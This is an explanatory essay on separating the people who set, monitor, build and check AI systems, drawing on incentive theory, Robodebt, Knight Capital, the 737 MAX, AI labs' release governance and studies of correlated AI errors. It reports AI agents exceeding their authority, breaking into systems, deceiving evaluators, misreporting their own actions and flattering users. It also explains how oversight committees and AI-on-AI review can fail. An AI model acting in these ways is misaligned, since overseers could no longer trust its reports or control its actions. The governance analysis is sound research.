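
When an engineer leaves, the successor needs the passwords, the tests and the reasons for odd-looking instructions. A line that forbids the agent from mentioning delivery dates may look unnecessary to someone who doesn't know about the complaint that prompted it. The successor also needs to know which instructions are obsolete and where copies of them remain, so that an update doesn't bring them back.

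The retailer can make the loss of its engineer hard to overlook by having the agent's permission to pay refunds expire every 90 days unless a named engineer reruns the tests and then renews it. The objective owner and the monitor should get a reminder two weeks before the permission expires, so that they can find a replacement engineer if needed before refunds stop.

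## What happens when the person who sets the objectives also monitors?

Suppose the retailer saves a salary by asking the head of sales, who decides what the refund agent is for, to monitor it as well. She can switch it off without anyone's permission. In June she sees that six in ten customers are getting store credit. Her department is well ahead of its target, partly because less cash is going out. Her bonus depends on that target and she gets no reward for monitoring, so monitoring the agent well can only cost her money. She could honestly decide to watch the figures for another month before acting.

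### Effort goes where the reward is

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. (The "agent" in their title is a person who works for somebody else.) Pay by results makes people work harder, but it also steers their attention toward the measured tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes expect these teachers to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may neglect the machines.

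An employee with limited attention will keep moving hours to another task as long as they are better rewarded there. When the head of sales spends an hour on a promotion, she raises a sales figure that the whole company sees. If she spends that hour reading refund conversations instead, she usually finds no problems, and fixing any she does find may lower her sales.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the employer should make the rewards for any task that competes with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the employer can measure part of the work well. This depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as most salaried staff do.

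If the retailer also paid the head of sales for monitoring, she would have reason to raise needless alarms if she earned a bonus for each one, or to keep quiet about problems if she earned it for each month without an alarm. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also encourage a task by cutting the rewards for whatever competes with it. Taking refunds out of her sales target would probably improve her monitoring more than any bonus would, though it would also make her care less about what refunds cost.

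Two separate jobs avoid this trade-off. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger incentives in the first, even when the two employees are equally able. The retailer would have a head of sales on commission and a monitor on a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom needed extra assumptions to get this result, and they call their findings on job design "intriguing and suggestive". The result is a reason to expect separation to help, but it doesn't show how much. They also find that only one person should be responsible for each task, which counts against a compromise in which the head of sales shares the monitor's work.

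### A threshold four times too high

The conflict also affects how she acts on evidence. The refund agent's owner felt the full cost of a stop but only a quarter of the loss, so the owner's threshold for stopping it was 40%, while the retailer's was 10%. The same gap can open when a manager bears only a small part of both. Suppose a firm would lose 100 by halting a system and 1,000 from the harm that halting would prevent. It should halt when the chance of harm is above 100 / 1,000 = 10%. The manager deciding whether to halt would lose 20 in bonus and standing by doing so, and would bear 50 of the harm if it happened, so she halts only above 20 / 50 = 40%.

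| | Firm | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of halting | 100 | 20 |
| Cost of the harm | 1,000 | 50 |
| Expected cost of carrying on when p is 25% | 250 | 12.5 |
| Best choice when p is 25% | Halt | Carry on |

Whenever the chance of harm is between 10% and 40%, she keeps running a system that her firm would want stopped. At 25%, her choice costs the firm 150 on average.

She bears 20% of the cost of a halt but only 5% of the harm. Her threshold is the firm's multiplied by the ratio of those shares, so it is four times as high. If the shares were equal, her threshold would match the firm's, even if she had little at stake. For example, if the firm lowered her sales target for every day the system was off, so that a halt cost her 5 instead of 20, she would halt at 5 / 50 = 10%, just as the firm would. Making her bear 200 of the harm would have the same effect, but few managers have that much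 to lose.

The gap between the firm's threshold for halting and the manager's grows with the stakes, because the most she can lose is her job. If the harm would cost 10,000, the firm should halt at a 1% chance of harm. The manager still loses at most 50, so she still waits for a 40% chance.

A firm, like the manager, may not bear all the losses from a failure. If the same failure would also cause outsiders losses of 4,000, someone who counted everybody's losses would halt the system when the chance of failure reached 100 / 5,000 = 2%. A monitor with no stake in sales who applied the firm's 10% threshold would still let it run too long. Separating roles inside a company corrects for the manager's interests but not the company's, which matters a great deal when the system could harm outsiders.

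The arithmetic assumes that everyone knows p. In practice it has to be estimated, in this case by the manager, who decides how hard to look. If she suspects a 15% chance of harm, she has a reason not to investigate further, because doing so might leave a record that she knew about the risk.

### Why two advocates can find more than one neutral inquirer

A monitor who has a stake could be replaced by one who has none, which is the natural alternative, or by two people with opposite stakes. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to consider the second option.

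Suppose the retailer's board can restrict the refund agent, give it more freedom or leave it alone. There may be evidence for restricting it, such as customers who never learned that they could have cash, evidence for giving it more freedom, or both. The board can't observe the work of finding this evidence, so it can reward people only according to its final decision. It could ask one neutral analyst to look for both kinds. If the analyst finds only one kind, the board acts on it. If the analyst finds both, they cancel out and the board leaves the agent alone, as it would if the analyst found nothing.

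The board can't easily tell a thorough analyst from an idle one, because finding both kinds of evidence leads to the same decision as finding neither. If a diligent search has an even and independent chance of finding each kind, it finds both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. Half of all diligent searches therefore end in the same decision as no search at all, and the board can't reward that outcome without also rewarding idleness. If it rewards only a change of policy, an analyst who has found one kind of evidence has a reason to stop, because finding the other kind would leave the policy unchanged.

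With two advocates, one looks only for reasons to restrict the agent and the other only for reasons to trust it. Each gets a reward when the board decides in their favor, so neither loses anything by finding evidence that hurts the other's case. The board considers what both have found before it decides.

By this argument, a head of sales who monitors her own agent is an advocate without an opponent. The argument also suggests that the retailer should ask its monitor to make the best case for stopping the agent, and have someone other than the monitor or the head of sales decide. This conflicts a little with letting the monitor halt the agent alone, but the retailer can do both if the monitor stops the agent first and the two sides then argue about whether to restart it.

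Advocates may hide what hurts their case, and a monitor judged by the problems it finds will tend to see problems where there are none. The argument also assumes that the employer keeps its promises. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study what happens when the decision maker does not commit to payments that depend on the outcome, a commitment they note Dewatripont and Tirole allow. A board that promised to reward the monitor for any justified halt may not want to pay after a halt loses it a weekend's sales.

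### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when the people who need a system's results also judge whether it is working properly. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a program that did fixed arithmetic, not an agent, to claim back welfare payments. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

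A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The program divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If someone had no work for half the year and correctly claimed benefits, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half, they would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The program would calculate a debt for the months when they had earned nothing. They then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

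The Department of Human Services proposed the scheme and ran it, and people who disputed a debt had to complain to that department first. In the 2015 budget, the government counted on saving about A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included the scheme. After that, stopping the scheme would also have left a shortfall in the budget. The people who received the false debts bore most of the harm. The manager in the example above had the same kind of mismatch between her two shares.

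Lawyers raised the problem several times.

| Date | Legal warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal that goes to Cabinet in 2015 says that no change in the law is necessary |
| March 2017 | A member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals finds that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | Human Services does not appeal, which would have led to a public ruling, and the scheme continues |
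| August 2018 | An outside law firm sends Social Services a draft advice that the method is unlawful | Social Services never has the draft finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concludes that the method is unlawful | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November |

The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. He rejects the finding. The Commission also found that the secretary of Human Services knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, aware that the promised savings depended on averaging. She had described the omission as an oversight.

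In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund 470,000 debts. The Federal Court approved a settlement the following year, and Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million. The government repaid that money, dropped the remaining claims and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

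Conflicting incentives aren't the only explanation. Some of the officials involved seem to have believed that averaging was an old and accepted practice, and the ministers wanted to look tough on welfare. The government also had people who were supposed to check the scheme. The lawyers who gave the first warning worked in a different department, but they could only advise. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which was independent of both departments, investigated in 2017, but the Commission found that officials had misled the investigation. The people who could have stopped the scheme needed its savings, and they controlled much of what everybody else knew about it.

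### Two release decisions at OpenAI

A company that develops AI models faces the same conflict whenever it decides whether to release one. If it delays, it loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, and it can see both losses immediately. Any harm from the release is uncertain, would come later and would fall partly on other people.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged them in bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later wrote that the update had looked good in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear,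 so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the evaluations and A/B tests, and later called this the wrong decision.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument fits both the training and the evaluation of the model in this case. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure whether people like an answer, not whether it is good for them. It then judged the result largely by whether people liked it. The argument applies even if nobody thought about revenue, and a disinterested judge with the same figures might also have released the model. OpenAI's remedy was to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and the A/B tests look good.

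In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision and chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jain also said that the model went beyond its instructions without asking for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

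So OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but it is harder to say how much they can stop, because GPT-6.1 Astra was unusually easy to give up. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, as Gangwar notes, so it had plenty to sell. Releasing a model that tended to exceed its authority also looked unusually risky that week. On September 28, the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, it apologised to Australia for the agent that had broken into a Medicare data portal. In the terms of the example, OpenAI lost less than usual by halting and expected to bear more of the harm from a release. The safety staff also had test scores this time, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only had a feeling.

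Earlier that summer, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face. After that, OpenAI did pause one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's new security requirements. Nobody has shown that a wish to avoid such costs influenced the June advice, but whoever gave it would have known that a halt would be costly.

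### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had very little independence when the board set it up in May 2024. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the authority to delay launches (Fortune, 2024).

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for not objecting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not be a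 director of the company. On safety and security, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

That last rule is aimed at the conflict of incentives. It requires directors to disregard the shareholders' loss and consider the harm to everybody. But it doesn't remove the directors' own stake in the decision. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the committee's three other members were also on OpenAI's board. Someone who has to ignore the shareholders at one meeting and look after their money at the next may find it hard to keep the two duties separate. The attorney general evidently saw this difficulty, since directors who sit on both boards must have annual training on their duties to each.

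The Foundation has since added a member without that difficulty. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and the committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his other job advising the US government on AI standards, he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell Fortune in 2025 whether it had ever held up a release. According to Not For Private Gain, he later testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that there had been no pushback. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked it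 to give up much. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the nonprofit has any dedicated oversight staff. If it has none, the committee's part-time members depend heavily on the company for what they know about its models.

Most decisions will never reach the committee as a dispute. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether to release the model, and also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The company's board may reverse the release decision afterwards. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and in August it announced plans to revise it.

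Anthropic and Google DeepMind place the decision with senior managers too.

| Developer | Who decides | Who else is involved | What else the deciders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designate | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The chief executive runs the whole business |
| Anthropic (policy of 2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release | The officer, Jared Kaplan, is a co-founder and the chief science officer |
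| Google DeepMind (framework of February 2025) | Councils of senior staff | A Google-wide compliance council may also review the case | Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist, leads one council; Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chairs another |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to check that the company meets its own safety policy, including before it trains or releases a model. Kaplan took on that job in October 2024 and kept his scientific one. Employees can report breaches of the policy to him, or to the board if the report is about his own conduct. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. It can therefore replace directors who approve too much, although this strong power is slow to take effect.

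In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Kaplan defended the change, arguing that it would help nobody if one company stopped while its competitors carried on. He may be right, but he was responsible for holding the company to its policy and was also a senior leader of the research that the old promise might have stopped. Outsiders have no good way to tell which job shaped his view.

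At Google DeepMind, Legg and Ibrahim both work under Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory and answers to Google's chief executive. Google has no counterpart to OpenAI's nonprofit, so a researcher who thought a council had approved a dangerous model would have to appeal to people who also want the product.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for a check between these managers and the board. He uses the auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product and manage its risks. The second line supports and challenges them, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to belong here. The third line is internal audit, a team that takes no part in the core work and reports directly to the board, so the managers it examines don't control what the board hears. Schuett concedes that such a team slows things down and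 that senior managers can still capture it. At OpenAI, it could give the committee's part-time members a source of information other than the managers whose decisions they review.

### Why developers combine the roles

The companies have reasons for these overlaps, though they tend to describe their arrangements more than defend them. OpenAI is explicit about wanting speed. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets leaders decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so that the group cannot "filibuster", and says the group tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A committee that could block a release by failing to reach a conclusion would have a veto it didn't have to justify. But the same rule lets a chief executive in a hurry go ahead before the group has finished.

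Expertise is another reason, and probably the best one. Legg or Kaplan can often tell whether a strange test result comes from a flaw in the model or in the test, which is hard for a director who meets the company a few times a year. OpenAI relies on this knowledge in its newer monitoring of training runs. It writes that when the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the research team along with the safety and security teams. The researchers lose the most from a pause, but they may also be the first to recognize a false alarm.

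OpenAI limits this conflict with a deadline. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when staff who saw something odd needed a reason to stop the evaluation. A researcher can still be too quick to argue that an alarm is false, but being unsure is no longer enough to keep a run going.

Early influence is a third reason. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported from the job advertisement that OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads the technical work on severe risks, belongs to the safety organisation but works across research, policy and product teams. Someone who works with the product team in March can get a dangerous feature redesigned, whereas an outsider who first sees it in September can only approve or refuse it. But by then the person who worked with the team has helped to design what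 they are judging.

These are good arguments for consulting researchers and product managers, but weaker ones for letting them make the final decision. Kaplan could explain a test result to a decision maker who didn't also lead research, just as the head of sales could explain the Christmas rush to the retailer's monitor. European data protection law already separates the jobs this way by barring a company's data protection officer from deciding why and how the company uses personal data. A chief executive can't hand over the whole decision as easily, because he is responsible for both the company's safety and its revenue. But the company can make it harder for him to overrule the safety staff quietly. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so they can find out if he released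 a model against the group's advice.

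## What happens when whoever builds the system also checks it?

An engineer may pass faulty work even with nothing to gain from it. Suppose the refund agent's engineer thinks the $200 limit applies to each payment, when the objective owner meant each order. The engineer sets the payment system to reject any payment above $200 and tests it with a claim for $350, which the system rejects. Two payments of $175 on the same order would expose the mistake, but someone who thinks the limit applies to each payment has no reason to try them. Even a hundred more careful tests could miss the fault, because the engineer would base them all on the same reading of the specification. Different incentives might have helped in the case of the head of sales, but they would not correct the engineer's misreading.

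AI models have the same problem when they test their own code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than tests written independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) asked models to write tests for code with a known bug. Only about 3% of the tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the corrected version, as a useful test should. Many others treated the bug as correct behaviour.

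### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Ghanem derives the covariance formula by looking at one case at a time. Let x be a case the work has to handle, such as two refunds on one order. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder makes an error on that case, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses the error if it is there. Writing E for the average over all cases, the share of cases in which an error gets past both is

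escape rate = E[b(x) × t(x)] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), can be large even if the two never speak to each other, because some cases are hard for everyone.

Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and the builder and checker are equally good.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Builder's error rate, b | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
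| Checker's miss rate, t | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Cases with an error that escapes | 0.01% | 25% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.059 × 0.059, or 0.35% of cases. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, about seven times as many. In 1,000 cases the builder makes 59 errors. A manager who assumed independence would expect three or four of them to get past the checker, but 25 do, nearly all in the hard cases. Making the checker perfect on easy cases would prevent almost none of those 25, while halving its miss rate on hard cases would prevent about half.

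Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), compares the two figures:

ρ = escape rate / (builder's error rate × checker's miss rate)

In the example, ρ is 7.2. A value of 1 means the builder and checker fail independently, and a higher value means they tend to fail together. A value below 1 means the checker is strongest where the builder is weakest, which is better than independence. To find the checker's general miss rate, an organisation needs somebody other than the builder to plant errors. ρ is then the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors divided by its miss rate on the planted ones, which here is 42.5% / 5.9%, or 7.2 again.

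The formula still assumes that, within any one case, an error by the builder doesn't make the checker more likely to miss it. That assumption also fails when one person does both jobs, because the engineer who misread the $200 limit while building will probably misread it again while checking. If the engineer missed all of their own errors, all 59 would go undetected.

### Programs that fail together

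In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether people who work separately make different mistakes. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and each answer is chosen by a vote among the programs' outputs. Voting works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and did not discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random cases. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those cases, far more than expected if the programs failed independently, and eight programs failed on two of them.

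In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the original specification, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million random cases, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

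Many of the failures came from the same geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three radar points can fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous even though a small one would contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

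Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very bad program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all failures by single programs. Voting protects well against an outlier like that because the other two programs outvote it. It can't correct a mistake two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

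Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve models, 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. Of the rest, 88% solved their problem completely, and taking a vote among groups of five programs raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. Groups drawn from a single model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made little difference, so asking the same model to "think differently" is a poor substitute for using another model.

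Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Counting failure patterns can therefore make a group of programs look more diverse than it is. No pair of models was more reliable than the best single model, so adding a second program may improve reliability less than using a better first one.

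### When AI models check AI models

These experiments compare builders with each other. A checker reads finished work and might have different weaknesses from a builder, so the evidence on AI models as checkers is more direct.

Models that grade text recognise their own writing and score it more favourably than people do, according to research by Panickssery and colleagues that Ghanem cites. Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve this, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled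 their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different developers had built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is probably because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, which would mislead people too.

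In contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that their stronger models failed in ways less similar to the other models. However, Goel and Kim looked at which wrong answer a model chose, whereas Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests a program failed, on problems where weak models shared elementary mistakes that strong ones avoided. All three studies used models that are now old.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten newer coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the agent's earlier work. On 16% of the chains, all ten agents failed on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one chain. The stronger models completed more of the requests, but they didn't succeed on different ones.

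Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models share no blind spot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The models may also share blind spots, but these correlations alone don't show whether they do.

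Cuadron and Gupta also tested the ten models as reviewers. Each judged 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but rejected about half of the correct code. The wrong code came from agents that had already submitted it as finished, so it contained the kind of error that a second check needs to catch.

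Models trained to criticise code may do better. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which such models caught more bugs than unaided people did. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with a model made fewer false reports than the model alone.

A reviewer's skill can matter more than its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them without running the code. The reviewer could keep or replace each solution. The table shows how many final solutions were correct.

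| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably by reviewing it, so self-review can help. When it reviewed Claude's work, however, it repaired 3 solutions and broke 13 that had been correct. GPT-5.5's work improved most when Claude reviewed it, but the result was no better than Claude's own unreviewed work. Some of that gain may have come from Claude being a better programmer and rewriting the solutions, rather than from a new reviewer finding faults.

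In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. One review by the model that had written the pieces plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so its advantage over the original model could again come from a difference in skill. The study is small, and Song could not verify some of its records.

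### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after a mistake that a second person could probably have found in minutes. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician installing new trading software on eight servers failed to copy it to one of them. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

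The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new software reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg therefore kept sending new orders to the market even after the customers' orders had been filled. The server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes.

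Knight's staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so Power Peg began to run on those as well. They apparently suspected the new software rather than the old code it had replaced.

Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

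The missing copy was not a hard case in the formula's sense. The technician presumably thought the job was finished and had no reason to look again, but a colleague with a list of eight servers could have compared them without any special insight, and so could an ordinary program. We can't tell from the SEC's account whether a reviewer would have noticed, but a second check takes the least effort and is most likely to work on this kind of error.

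### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

Boeing's error was harder to find because its tests relied on the same assumption as its design. The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

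Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted push from MCAS. It tested this in a simulator, but the NTSB reported in September 2019 that the tests had reproduced only the push, not the false sensor reading that would cause it. On a real flight, the false reading also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews of the two aircraft faced a much harder problem than the pilots in the simulator. Boeing had left the same thing out of both the design and the test, like the engineer who tests the refund limit with a single large claim.

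The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, might have questioned the assumption, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated this arrangement and published its final report in September 2020. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

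Shared blind spots explain only part of this case. In a 2016 survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. An outside checker could have helped with both problems, but only if it designed some of the tests instead of just reading Boeing's results.

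### Does only the builder know enough to check?

The FAA had a reason to rely on Boeing's staff, since a regulator can hardly hire enough people who know an airliner as well as its manufacturer does. Delegation began long before the 737 MAX, and American airliners had become extremely safe under it. In software too, an outsider may need weeks to understand a system its engineer has worked on for years, and Xiang and colleagues found that a less capable reviewer can do damage. In Song's experiment, the model that had written the code was slightly better at reviewing code than any outside model, though worse at reviewing documents.

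A checker often needs to know only what the system should do, not how it works. Cuadron and Gupta tested how little an outside checker needs to tell an agent. Without an outside check, their agents completed 51% of the chains of requests. When the agents learned from an outside check only that a request had failed, and had one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. Starting over without that message did not help. Telling the agents once which test had failed helped about as much as telling them three times only that the request had failed.

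The message mattered because an unnoticed error spoils later work. A request that built on faulty code failed about twice as often as one that built on sound code, but once an agent had repaired an error, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the error had never occurred. False alarms did fairly little harm, since rejecting one in ten correct pieces of work reduced the share of projects completed by at most two percentage points.

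The outside check in the experiment used hidden tests that a real checker wouldn't have, so the result shows the value of a very good checker. Even with those tests, more than half of the errors survived the repair attempt. An outsider can report an error, but someone who understands the system still has to find the cause.

Builders therefore need to help with the checking, but they don't have to choose the tests. At the retailer, an employee who used to handle refunds by hand could write test claims from the specification before seeing the engineer's tests. She may know nothing about the payment software, but she has probably dealt with customers who split a claim in two. The engineer could then help her run the tests and interpret strange results. If the engineer chose the claims and she only watched, she would add little to the check except her approval.

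### What makes a second check independent

Teams or vendors that meet the IEEE definition of independence can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same AI model, and a buyer may not be able to tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

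Ghanem lists several things a builder and a checker can share. The fix for the refund agent's problem depends on which of these shared things causes it.

| What they share | What could get past both | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model or its training data | A fake photograph that the model finds convincing | A person who judges before seeing the agent's answer, or a different model that has done well on such photographs |
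| Instructions and records | A refund that the log wrongly lists as paid | The payment company's own statement |
| A reading of the specification | Two payments of $175 on one order | Tests by someone who has not seen the engineer's work |
| The specification itself | A photograph rule that shuts out blind customers | A review by the objective owner, with customers' complaints |

Ordinary software, such as the program that adds up the refunds on each order, doesn't share an AI model's tendencies. But it checks only what its author thought to include, so the engineer who misread the limit shouldn't write it.

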